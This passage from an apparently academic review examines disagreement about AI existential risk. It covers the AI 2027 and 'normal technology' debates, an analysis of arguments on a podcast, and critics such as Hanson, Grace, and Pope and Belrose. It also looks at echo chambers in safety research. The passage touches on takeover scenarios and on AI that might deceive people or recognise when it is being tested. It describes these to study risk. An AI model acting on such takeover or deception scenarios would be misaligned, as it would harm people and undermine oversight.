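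Much of their argument concerned how quickly people are already adopting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had studied about 50 uses of software that predicts individuals' behaviour or outcomes, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also cited a sepsis-detection tool that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The AI Futures Project replied that these examples came from an earlier generation of AI and that the boldest users, not the most cautious, set the pace. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

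These figures are compatible with slow adoption, because a person who consults ChatGPT once counts as a user. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but that its use took up only 0.5–3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that time is a poor measure of importance, since an official could get a whole tariff policy from AI in one session. Its scenario also depends mainly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, so the habits of doctors and lawyers are weak evidence for either side, and use inside the AI companies is much more important.

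Another dispute was over how much experience AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely let them practise freely. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. Future AI might also learn from less experience, in which case the need for real-world data wouldn't set a fixed limit on how fast it improves. A skeptic could answer that a teenager has already spent sixteen years learning how objects and people move. Even so, learning to drive doesn't in principle require decades of driving.

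The two sides disagreed about which question mattered most. For the AI Futures Project, it was whether AI will improve itself. Narayanan and Kapoor barely discuss this in their essay, because they think the main obstacles lie outside AI systems and better technical design can't remove them. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they complain that the reply mostly "talks past us".

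One dispute concerned Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, answered that there is no reason evolution would have made people as good at forecasting as anything could be. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had explicitly rejected biology as the measure of human ability. They argue that what people can do depends on their tools, including AI, so better AI may also make human forecasters better. This clarifies their prediction but makes it harder to test, since a team that relies heavily on AI could match an AI while contributing little itself.

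### Asking for a scenario

The two teams also met in person many times. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) brought Narayanan and Daniel Kokotajlo together to look for common ground in November 2024, before either essay appeared. Eli Lifland debated Kapoor on 6 May 2025, and in June Bankless' *AI Debate* (2025) presented another conversation between Kokotajlo and Narayanan. By September, Narayanan and Kapoor had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over about a year. They preferred these to written rebuttals because each side could ask stupid questions before anyone published the result.

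dkalish reports in *Existential and/or Normal Technology* that, in the May debate, Lifland called Kapoor's forecast plausible, though much less likely than his own. Both men wanted AI companies to be more open about what their models can do, and governments to prepare for disruption to jobs. But Kapoor expected checking AI's work to become an important part of many people's jobs, while Lifland thought people would do this only briefly, until AI was better at checking too.

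Kokotajlo's request that Kapoor describe his own vision of the future exposed a more basic disagreement about whether such forecasting is meaningful. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* team often asks them what the world will look like in 2027, and they answer that it will look much as it did in 2025. The team then asks about 2035, 2045 or whichever year they think will be different, and regards their lack of a concrete scenario as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such forecasting is "only a meaningful activity within their worldview". They believe that the future depends heavily on what people and institutions choose to do, so very different futures are possible, including the one in *AI 2027*.

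Narayanan and Kapoor found the technical predictions in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay *What 2026 looks like* eerily accurate. They found its predictions about society mostly wrong, even about the direction of change, as Kokotajlo conceded. If a talented forecaster can foresee the technology but not its social effects, a detailed story about society in 2045 may be worth little.

But Kokotajlo's essay is also a good argument for writing scenarios. People could discover which parts were wrong only because he had written them down, while someone who describes no particular future is hard to prove wrong. Kokotajlo has also asked other critics to write their own scenarios, and readers on an AI safety forum disagreed about whether this was fair. One thought there were easier ways to settle a narrow objection. Another replied that discussions of the future of AI badly lack detail, and that Kokotajlo had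 provided enough of it to be entitled to ask others for some.

Narayanan and Kapoor have offered other ways to test their view, including their prediction about election forecasting. They also run a project that compares AI agents and plan to turn it into an early-warning system that shows when agents cross thresholds for major effects on the world. Their reply is therefore more than an evasion, but anyone comparing the two views over decades has a detailed story from one side and a causal theory from the other.

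They also resist attempts to find a position halfway between the two essays, saying that each is a coherent worldview and that mixing them risks inconsistency. If they are wrong, they say, they will probably be wrong wholesale. They add that their own essay could be considered skeptical only "in the Silicon Valley bubble." Their expectations about jobs, for instance, seem bolder than those of most economists who study the subject. This matters for the charge of narrowness because neither side represented people who think AI will have little effect on the economy.

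### The joint essay

In July 2025, Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted an essay, which Kapoor's and Larsen's teams revised until it represented both their views. Asterisk published it on 12 November with eleven points of agreement, several of which still hide a difference between the teams.

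| Subject | What both teams accept | What the *AI 2027* authors think | What Narayanan and Kapoor think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Nobody has solved it, and people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned | Solving it is extremely important for strong AGI, because other controls will probably fail | It helps, but other controls can also manage AI's effects |
| Critical systems | Current AI should not have autonomous control of them | AI might take on more responsibility once people have rigorously shown that it is safe | Controlling AI will remain work for people |
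| Tests of ability | AI may beat experts on most existing tests within a few years | Some tests are important evidence of how close automated AI research is | High scores don't mean that AI can do the corresponding job |
| Everyday tasks | In 2029 AI may still fail at simple ones, such as booking a flight | Developers will probably fix this within ten years | It will probably take much longer |
| AI that automates AI research | Rapid progress in secret would be dangerous | It would lead to an intelligence explosion | A lack of real-world data and other obstacles could hold it back |

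The critical systems they had in mind include nuclear weapons, data centres and government decision-making. Both teams want independent auditors to evaluate AI systems during training and at the end of it, and they support stronger protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test the systems. They also want governments to hire people who understand AI well enough to follow what the companies are doing.

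This is useful evidence for the removal test. Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea that superintelligence is near, yet they support auditing, openness and limits on AI's authority, policies that don't depend on the field's most disputed premise. A pause in AI development isn't among the eleven points, as the test would predict, because the case for an urgent pause depends on transformative AI arriving soon.

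The failed search for near-term disagreement is harder to interpret. The authors say they disagree wildly about the long run, but the two theories made similar predictions about the next few years, so the failure may not mean that their views are closer than they seem. Yudkowsky and Christiano had the same trouble when they looked for something to bet on. When predictions are this similar, several more years of events might not show who is right.

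That overlap may have shrunk. In the joint essay, both teams thought strong AGI probably wouldn't arrive before 2029, but the *AI 2027* team agreed "only barely". Their estimates have since moved earlier, and by November 2026 Lifland and colleagues thought superhuman AI researchers would probably exist by 2027. If Narayanan and Kapoor still hold their 2025 view, the two teams now disagree about the near term, although they found no such disagreement at the workshop.

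Neither side gave up its main premise. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this would be more likely if AI achieved recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. Kokotajlo and his *AI 2027* coauthors changed their forecast dates because of events and new models, and did not credit these debates for any of the changes. When Kapoor and Kokotajlo later appeared together on the podcast Hard Fork, Kapoor still expected AI to spread like a normal technology, and Kokotajlo still thought an unprecedented acceleration was close.

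### Arguments on the Lex Fridman podcast

Public debates show what a few people chose to say to one another. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) looked for patterns across hundreds of conversations on the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, entrepreneurs and others talk for two or three hours at a time. They sorted the premises of each guest's argument into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. A causal premise is a claim that one thing leads to another, while a moral premise is a claim that something is good or bad. The 2026 revision counts forecasts separately from claims about present or past facts.

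The revised study covers nearly all episodes from April 2018 to March 2026. Two language models independently summarised what each guest said about AI and broke it into premises and conclusions, including unstated premises. Another model compared their results and made the final choice. The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one, except when both came from the same person, and had the models find where the two arguments in each pair disagreed.

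They were most interested in root disagreements, which would remain even if the speakers settled their other differences. If each kind of premise caused disagreement in proportion to how often speakers used it, the two columns below would match.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Causal | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | 38.6% | 19.0% |
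| Moral or other value judgement | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | about 5.5% | about 4% |

Causal claims and forecasts account for about two thirds of root disagreements over existential risk. The optimists tended to say that people design AI and can correct it as they go, and that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. The pessimists tended to say that AI will develop abilities and goals that its designers don't foresee. In a typical example, the study compares LeCun with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Both regarded extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun argued that AI will improve gradually, so safety measures can keep up, and that a world with many good AI systems could recover from failures. Yampolskiy thought nobody could guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, and that an existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.

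In arguments about jobs, nearly half of the root disagreements were about forecasts. When guests discussed AI companions, value judgements and definitions mattered more, because people disagreed about what counts as a genuine relationship. The sample on AI companions was small, and the difference could be chance, but it suggests that the method can detect moral disagreement.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the arguments that the models had extracted and accepted 196 without reservation. This check gives more confidence in the summaries than in the later step of finding the root of each disagreement, which is a harder judgement. The 9,182 pairs of arguments about existential risk come from about 200 conclusions, so they contain far less independent evidence than 9,182 unrelated pairs would. The researchers allowed for this in their margins of error.

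The finding agrees with the 2023 adversarial collaboration, in which skeptics and worried experts also differed mainly over forecasts and how the world works. But the lack of moral disagreement is ambiguous evidence that visible dissent is narrow. It could mean that values matter little to the dispute over existential risk, or that Fridman's guests share values that other people would question. Studying disagreements can't distinguish these explanations, because a premise that every guest accepts never appears as a disagreement. A critic who thinks that discussing extinction distracts from discrimination might make no argument about extinction, and would then be left out of this part of the analysis.

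Fridman's guests and the speakers in Toronto had to be invited and to accept. This favours famous people who enjoy arguing and already have a considered view. AI Impacts' surveys suggest that LeCun is much less worried about catastrophe than a typical AI researcher. He is also much better informed about the case for worry, since most of the researchers in Field's survey had at most heard the term "instrumental convergence". Nobody stages a debate with a researcher who gives catastrophe a 5% chance, has never read Bostrom or Russell, and has little interest in debating, although such researchers may be far more common than people like LeCun.

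## Long-standing dissenters close to the field

Several critics have known the safety field for years, often working beside its members, and still reject part of its central case. They are the strongest evidence against the claim that visible dissent is narrow, because they have clearly engaged with the arguments. But people in a field can publish its critics, and even employ them, without changing their own views.

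The philosopher of science Helen Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, offers a way to judge whether criticism is working. In her account, data never settle a theory by themselves, because background assumptions determine what the data are evidence for. A community therefore needs people with different points of view to check those assumptions. Longino sets four conditions:

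- Critics have recognised venues in which to attack evidence, methods and assumptions.
- The community shows uptake, meaning that its beliefs change over time in response to criticism.
- Critics and defenders share some standards, so that a criticism bears on what the community is trying to do. People may criticise the standards too.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, so that agreement comes from argument and not from power, money or the exclusion of dissenters.

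Longino wants to prevent any assumption from dominating "simply by virtue of its commonality or invisibility", which is close to what critics say has happened in AI safety. Her notion of equality doesn't require treating everyone as an expert on everything, and Rolin (2021) notes that her later work calls it "tempered" equality. Freedman (2009), in *Diversity and the Fate of Objectivity*, objects that the objectivity Longino describes amounts to agreement on a community's own standards. If so, a field could meet all four of Longino's conditions and still be wrong about AI.

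### Hanson against the sudden takeoff

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who then wrote for the same blog, argued about whether a single AI project could improve itself quickly enough to overpower the rest of the world. According to Astral Codex Ten, thousands of readers followed the exchange. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and their 2011 rematch at the trading firm Jane Street.

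Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help to improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. The closest real case he knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. By 1968 Engelbart's team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to taking over anything. Hanson argued that this was because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

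Hanson thought history supported this view. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry each made growth a hundred or more times faster, but the first movers' advantage shrank. Humans displaced their rivals. Farming spread about half through farmers taking land and half through neighbours copying them. Northern Europe industrialised early, but it depended on a larger economy, and other countries could copy it. Hanson attributed the shrinking advantage mainly to information leaking more easily, so he expected the first movers in AI to gain only a modest lead.

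Yudkowsky replied that these comparisons miss what is new about AI. If a labourer pushes a wheelbarrow at a constant speed, the distance covered grows steadily. If the speed is always proportional to the distance already covered, the distance grows exponentially. Evolution improved brains, and brains improved tools, but the tools did little to redesign brains, so the source of the improvements hardly changed. Yudkowsky thought this was why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team didn't. An AI that could rewrite its own code would remove that limit.

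Hanson answered that economists had spent decades testing ideas about which innovations speed up growth, while Yudkowsky's theory was new and rested on a handful of events, most of them in the distant past. He also pointed out that a machine that could change its own design might not know which changes would help.

According to Kaj Sotala's summary in the book, Hanson saw less than a 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly, without warning, go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, while Yudkowsky saw more than a 10% chance. But both thought that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, and that some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. At Jane Street, Hanson told the audience there was a chance that Yudkowsky was right. A writer at Econlib agreed with Hanson that change would be gradual, but was surprised that Hanson found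 superintelligence plausible at all.

Hanson got a thorough hearing. Yudkowsky called him the strongest critic of a local intelligence explosion by about an order of magnitude, and Yudkowsky's own institute published their debate as a book. In 2013 Yudkowsky also wrote a technical report with a section on the point they disputed, whether an intelligence explosion would be local or distributed. Dai and Crowley still recommend the book to newcomers in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers.

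Hanson's views had much less uptake. Yudkowsky later admitted that deep learning had scaled and generalised earlier and faster than the picture he had defended against Hanson implied, but he used this to argue that a takeoff might begin with a less capable AI than he could confidently predict. The field has largely stopped imagining, as Yudkowsky did in 2011, a small team in a basement with a brilliant idea, but probably more because modern systems cost so much to train than because of Hanson.

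In a 2014 post, Hanson accepted that machines would eventually do almost every mental task better than people, but he still found a local intelligence explosion hard to believe. In 2023 he argued that much of the fear of AI is really fear of a future whose inhabitants have different values, and that human descendants would have different values too. On this view, a change of values is not in itself a catastrophe. The obvious reply is that human descendants would probably still care about happiness and friendship and would have no reason to kill us, while a misaligned AI might not care about those things and might have a reason to kill us.

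### Superhuman ability without a single agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, disputed a different premise, that superintelligence would be an agent with its own goals. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre that Nick Bostrom directed, he proposed that advanced AI would consist of many services, each with a limited task, budget and deadline. One might design a bridge, another might check the design, and others might develop new services. Together they could outperform people at everything, and even speed up AI research, though none would have goals that lasted beyond its task.

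Critics of this idea argue that customers will pay for AI that acts for them over long periods, since stopping to consult a person is slow. Companies now sell AI agents, which seems to support the critics. Drexler's defenders can reply that an agent with a limited assignment is still a service, so the question is how long and open-ended the assignments become. Someone might still build a dangerous agent, although Drexler expected people to have powerful services to defend themselves.

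Katja Grace is a critic very close to the field, since she runs AI Impacts, the project behind the large surveys of AI researchers. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she divides the argument for existential risk from AI into three steps: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be about as bad for us as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. She finds gaps in each step.

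Grace objects to the first step because "goal-directed" covers very different things. A perfect maximiser, which always does whatever best serves its goal, has reason to control everything. But a housekeeping robot could reliably tidy the house by following a huge number of rules about what to do in each situation, without ever looking for new ways to achieve tidiness. If maximisers are hard to use safely, customers have a reason to prefer something less single-minded. Grace imagines AI that tries to make Walmart profitable the way a person would, without inventing nanotechnology to manipulate shoppers' brains.

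On the second step, Grace disputes Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, meaning that leaving out one part, such as boredom, could produce a future that repeats the same pleasant moment forever. She argues that a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, as a child drawing a face might forget the nose, but machine learning systems trained on many examples almost never make that mistake with faces. A reader commented on the essay that people can see at once whether a face is right, but can't easily check whether a machine has learned their values.

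Her third objection is that human power comes mostly from shared knowledge and cooperation. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while an average American today can buy drinks from across the world. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. So an AI somewhat smarter than any person would still be far weaker than a society.

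Grace then repeats the argument with "corporation" in place of "AI". Corporations pursue goals that differ from ours, and they can do things no individual can, but few people expect them to end humanity. Defenders could reply that AI is different because corporations are made of people, who can restrain them, but then the original argument should include that difference. She concludes that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", but doesn't see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

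Defenders replied that people will keep assigning AI harder tasks, such as preventing all diseases or winning an election against an opponent who also has AI. They argued that unprecedented achievements require new methods, some of which will involve gathering resources or manipulating people, and that one system would eventually be strong enough to take over.

A commenter objected that this compares a future AI with the world of 2022, and argued that people will also get better at controlling AI and can use some systems to check others. The Spanish conquest of the Inca Empire began with 168 soldiers, and a much smaller modern force could probably do the same to an unchanged Inca Empire, but no soldier today could single-handedly take over even a small city. One of the defenders agreed that their reply hadn't dealt with this well, then gave other reasons to worry, including a fast takeoff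 and a gradual loss of control in which AI never visibly rebels.

The criticism had a small but clear effect here, though on a detail and not on the conclusion. Another reader, in *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, thought all three steps likely, accepted that the overall assessment would change if any one of them failed, and checked each of Grace's objections for a reason to reconsider.

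### Doubts about how far the arguments reach

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster active in effective altruism, published a long post in January 2023 about his unease with very high estimates of existential risk from AI, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. He thought the risk was important but denied that the arguments could support near-certainty, partly because they use imprecise concepts in long chains of reasoning. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of holding, all five hold only about a third of the time. He also suspected that people who find the case convincing spend years improving it, while people who find it unconvincing move on. In November 2025 Sempere added on social media that some people want particular AI threats to be real so badly that they bend the evidence to fit.

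A defender can answer that a catastrophe might happen in several ways, so ruling out one doesn't remove the danger. Vague concepts also make confident reassurance harder to justify. Both replies support a substantial risk, which Sempere accepts, but not near-certainty.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, both machine learning researchers, are more optimistic. They reject the premise that aligned AI will be much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive. In a 2023 essay they point out that developers can read and change every connection in an artificial neural network and test copies of it in any number of situations. Parents and animal trainers often succeed with much less control. Pope also thinks evolution is a poor comparison for AI training, though safety researchers often use it because evolution selected people for having children but produced people who use contraception.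 His reason is that evolution could only shape the genes that build a brain, while training directly adjusts the network itself.

The most serious reply to Pope and Belrose is that developers can see a system's billions of numbers without knowing which of them would make it deceive people. Tests are also less reassuring if a system can recognise when people are testing it, and today's successes may not extend to systems trained in very different ways. Pope and Belrose have a good case about AI like today's, but it settles the dispute only if later systems are similar.

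Alex Turner, a prominent safety researcher, is probably the clearest example of someone changing his mind while working with one of these critics. He had proved some of the theorems suggesting that keeping options open serves most possible goals. He then worked with Pope on a theory of how training shapes values, and came to doubt that his theorems revealed much about the systems people actually train, though he might have reached this view alone.

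The philosopher David Thorstad rejects more of the case than anyone else in this section. Besides his arithmetic about the value of the far future and his doubts about power-seeking, he questions whether AI could keep improving itself quickly enough to become vastly more intelligent than people. Good ideas get harder to find, and an AI that improved its own design would face the same trend. One well-known estimate is that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

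Yudkowsky answered a version of this objection in 2008. Natural selection on the human line was roughly constant in strength, yet the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step before it. Human brains are only about three times the size expected for a primate of our build, not a hundred times. This is decent evidence that better brains weren't getting much harder for evolution to find, but weaker evidence about software, where engineers may use up the easy improvements quickly. A stronger reply is that companies can copy AI systems that do research, so research effort might grow faster than the difficulty does. Neither reply shows that effort would outpace difficulty for long.

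### When a dissenter builds the technology

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil used to work at Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and received much of its funding from Open Philanthropy. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. They argue that automation will make people enormously richer, that predictions of an AI takeover are too flexible for evidence to refute, and that delay does serious harm by postponing medical progress. They therefore deny that misalignment is a good reason to slow down. They accept that AI will transform the world, although Erdil and Besiroglu said in 2025 that they expected this to take decades.

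Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment suggests the best reply, that the wealth may never reach people whose work nobody needs. Waiting for evidence of a takeover is also risky if the first clear evidence is the takeover itself. Opponents have pointed to the founders' financial interest, which is a reason to check the founders' claims carefully but doesn't answer them.

Some people in the field who had relied on Epoch as a neutral source were angry. The founders were now trying to bring about what these critics feared, so the anger doesn't show intolerance of disagreement. Still, someone in the field who comes to this view may have to leave its institutions to act on it, and those who remain will then look more united.

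### Who gets an answer

| Critic | Publication | Post or money from the field or organisations close to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hanson | MIRI published his debate with Yudkowsky | Research associate at the Future of Humanity Institute, and a grant from Open Philanthropy |
| Drexler | The Future of Humanity Institute published his report | Fellow of the institute |
| Grace | Her own project's site, and an interview on Hear This Idea's *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI* | Runs AI Impacts |
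| Sempere | His own blog and the Effective Altruism Forum | Researcher at a forecasting organisation with ties to effective altruism |
| Pope and Belrose | Their own site and the field's forums | Pope won $50,000 in an Open Philanthropy essay contest |
| Thorstad | The Global Priorities Institute issued his papers | Worked at the institute |
| Founders of Mechanize | Epoch AI, then their own company's site | Worked at Epoch AI |

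The field does well on Longino's first condition, since all of these critics had somewhere to publish. They also received replies. The condition about authority is harder to judge. The field's funders gave several of these critics jobs or money rather than simply excluding them, but a critic who depends on those funders has less freedom than one with a permanent post elsewhere, such as Hanson.

The evidence that the field accepted these criticisms is the weakest. Turner revised a premise, and one of Grace's opponents conceded a point, but it is hard to name a leading member of the field who dropped its main conclusion because of any of these critics. People seldom announce what changed their minds, so the field may have accepted more than the record shows. Ben Garfinkel's recollection of milder views around 2020 is consistent with this, but also with the field having accepted little.

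All these critics write in a style familiar to the field. Many state probabilities, publish on the same forums and take strange futures seriously, and Thorstad works through longtermists' own calculations. Insiders may therefore listen to them more readily than to equally informed outsiders. Testing this would require comparing how insiders respond to similar arguments from both groups. Grace wrote in 2022 that AI will compete with people who have AI tools of their own, and Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in 2025. Insiders answered both at length, which is evidence against such a bias, although Narayanan and Kapoor's essay was famous enough to be hard to ignore. Pope and Yann LeCun both argue that developers can correct machines as they build them. Only Pope won a prize from the field, but it came from an essay contest that LeCun had little reason to enter.

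Even a clear preference for familiar critics wouldn't necessarily be unfair, because the shared standards Longino describes exist partly to limit which criticisms a community must answer. The preference becomes a problem when critics dispute the standards themselves, as when an outsider objects to assigning a probability to extinction at all.

These cases can't show how the field treats informed critics in general, because critics everyone ignored are much less likely to be on any list. The seven entries in the table would be too few to prove much even if they were a random sample.

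The critics show that people can deny that takeoff will be sudden, that AIs will be unified agents, that alignment is difficult or that slowing down is worthwhile, and still take part in the debate. But only Thorstad seriously doubts that AI will far surpass human ability. The others mostly disagree about how that would happen and how dangerous it would be, so the Econlib writer's surprise at Hanson would apply to most of them too.

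## Epistemic bubbles and echo chambers

The field's long-standing critics got replies but seldom changed its conclusions. A group can end up with few effective critics either because its members rarely come across other views, or because they come across them but dismiss the people who hold them.

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguishes epistemic bubbles from echo chambers. An epistemic bubble is a social structure in which relevant voices are missing because members left them out, often by accident. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from friends who are reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear about every development in opera and ballet but might miss his country's slide into fascism, even though none of his friends had told him anything false.

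An echo chamber is a structure whose members have actively discredited other voices. Members trust one another far more than they trust outsiders, and to belong they must accept certain core beliefs, including reasons to distrust outsiders. A cult leader might warn followers that outsiders will call the group a cult. When outsiders do, the correct prediction gives followers a reason to trust the leader more.

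*A Survey on Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2021) draws on Nguyen to compare the two in three respects:

| | Epistemic bubble | Echo chamber |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Why other views are missing | Members left them out, perhaps without noticing | Members reject the people who hold them |
| How members regard outsiders | They have no prior reason to dismiss them | As unreliable, dishonest or malicious |
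| Effect of contrary evidence | It can change minds | It has little effect, or strengthens the belief |

Nguyen thinks that exposure to the missing arguments can break a bubble, but that members of an echo chamber first need to trust someone outside it. He gives the example of Derek Black, a neo-Nazi's child who became a young star of white nationalist radio. At college almost everyone shunned Black, but a Jewish student, Matthew Stevenson, kept inviting him to Shabbat dinners. Black slowly came to trust Stevenson, then spent years rebuilding his beliefs.

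### Criticism of the distinction

Researchers don't use the two terms consistently. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) notes that this has made findings hard to compare, and *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research* (2024) lists homophily, the tendency to associate with similar people, among the concepts used to define an echo chamber. By that definition, any close group of like-minded friends might qualify, whatever its members think of outsiders. Nguyen also objects that some researchers have denied that echo chambers exist because people read news from across the political spectrum, which is evidence only against bubbles.

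Pollock's *Epistemic Bubbles and Contextual Discordance* examines Nguyen's claim that a bubble is easy to shatter. That claim may not hold for AI, because someone can read the other side's papers and misunderstand them. Many safety researchers use "alignment" to mean controlling a system's goals, while ethics researchers are more likely to ask whose goals those are.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey argues that the structure of an echo chamber is neither good nor bad in itself. Nguyen partly agrees, saying that an opponent of the Nazis during their rise in Germany would have been wise to distrust most people. So even if someone showed that safety researchers distrust their critics, we would still need to ask whether the critics deserve it.

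Nguyen also suspects that someone usually sets up an echo chamber on purpose, or at least maintains it, to gain power. A milder version may form without anyone doing this. Scientists can't directly observe who is reliable, so they often give more trust to colleagues whose beliefs match their own. This shortcut is reasonable, but according to *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization* (2018), a large body of modelling work shows that it consistently leads to polarization.

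### Who writes papers with whom

If safety researchers are in an epistemic bubble, it may be visible in their choice of collaborators. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, used a language model to discard irrelevant papers, and kept 6,442. They labelled authors according to the terms in their papers and linked co-authors. Excluding authors with only one paper in the set left 4,564.

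In this network, 83.1% of links were within the safety camp or within the ethics camp. If the camps were about the same size and people chose collaborators regardless of camp, the figure would be about 50%. Roytburg and Miller compared the result with two null models, which are artificial networks without the pattern they were looking for. In one, they kept every collaboration but assigned the safety and ethics labels at random. In the other, they kept each author's number of collaborators but randomised who worked with whom. The real network was significantly more divided than either.

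The divide is probably real, but 83.1% may overstate it. Authors get their labels from their papers, so two people who write a safety paper together both become more likely to count as safety authors. The network would therefore look somewhat divided even if people chose co-authors without regard to field, and neither null model reproduces this effect.

The figure also seems to obscure the people in between. Of the 4,564 authors, 51% were mixed, meaning they had used terms from both camps. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations were with other safety authors, and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with other ethics authors. If they describe these percentages correctly, collaborations with mixed authors can make up at most about 4% of the total. That is implausibly low for half the network, so the calculation probably left out most mixed authors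 or assigned them to one side.

Roytburg and Miller's most striking claim is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the safety and ethics camps, but their detailed results concern authors. They found the shortest chain of co-authors connecting pairs of safety and ethics authors, and 88.1% of these chains ran through the best-connected 5% of authors. When they assigned the labels at random, the figure was 86.4%, so almost any division of these people into two camps would have given a similar result. The concentration arises because a few people write a great many papers, and it is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics.

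Another of their measures is more informative. Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five links of each other, against 21.5% when the labels were random. But an even smaller share of pairs of ethics authors, 15.0%, were that close, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of two closed camps.

Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, journals and forum posts, where much of the safety field publishes. Their safety terms included "AI robustness", "explainability" and "testing", so many of their safety authors may have no particular interest in catastrophic risk. They also compared safety researchers with ethics researchers, not skeptics. Ethics researchers are a partial substitute because they generally doubt that uncontrollable AI is coming soon, but the data can't show whether safety researchers avoid skeptics like Yann LeCun or Arvind Narayanan.

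*What holds AI safety together?*, a draft by two doctoral students in social science, reports a more encouraging result. It covers 200 AI safety papers from 2015 to 2025 and finds that over 95% of their 1,815 authors belonged to a single connected network. People who had worked at more than one institution made up less than 10% of authors but over 60% of the quarter who most often linked others. The leading AI companies published a lot but collaborated less widely than universities did.

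This doesn't contradict Roytburg and Miller, because the students asked whether the safety field is connected internally, not whether it is open to others. Being connected is also a weak property, since one co-authored paper is enough to join two otherwise separate groups. The students chose the papers by hand, partly from reading lists compiled by people in or near the field, to represent what its members regard as the canon, so the sample can't show what those members have left out. Commenters pointed out that one training programme had contributed to about 185 papers. They also suspected that universities look central partly because such programmes borrow mentors from them.

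### Who mentions whom

People can learn from work without co-writing it, so references are a better test of omission than co-authorship. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 1,780 safety papers and 1,775 ethics papers. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences. The safety papers included preprints from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, which fills one of the gaps in Roytburg and Miller's data. A language model scored each paper on how far its authors discussed the other field and how far they combined the two fields' concerns.

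| What the paper's authors did | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never referred to the other field | 60% | 75% |
| Referred to it without engaging with its positions | 34% | 21% |
| Connected both fields' concerns, but barely discussed the other's positions | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Discussed the other field's positions and combined the two | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| Rejected the other field's framing | 0.3% | 1.5% |

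Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classify 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement", which they describe as a deliberate refusal to engage with the tensions between the fields. Their scores can't show that anyone refused deliberately. Researchers who make image classifiers more robust have no obvious reason to discuss racial bias or extinction, but their paper would count as disengagement. The result fits Nguyen's description of a bubble better, because other voices are absent and nobody need have excluded them on purpose.

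AI safety and AI ethics researchers both leave out the other field, and on this measure ethics researchers do so more. Work that combines the fields is mostly about whose values AI should follow. None of the 59 papers that seriously combined them dealt with making systems robust to attack, a subject of about a fifth of the papers that didn't engage with the other field.

The scores are rough. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers themselves, their initial agreement with the model was only moderate for engagement and lower for combining concerns. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores, so the final agreement is less independent than it looks. They also left out online forums, where safety researchers may discuss other fields more openly or more rudely.

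### Why safety researchers publish for one another

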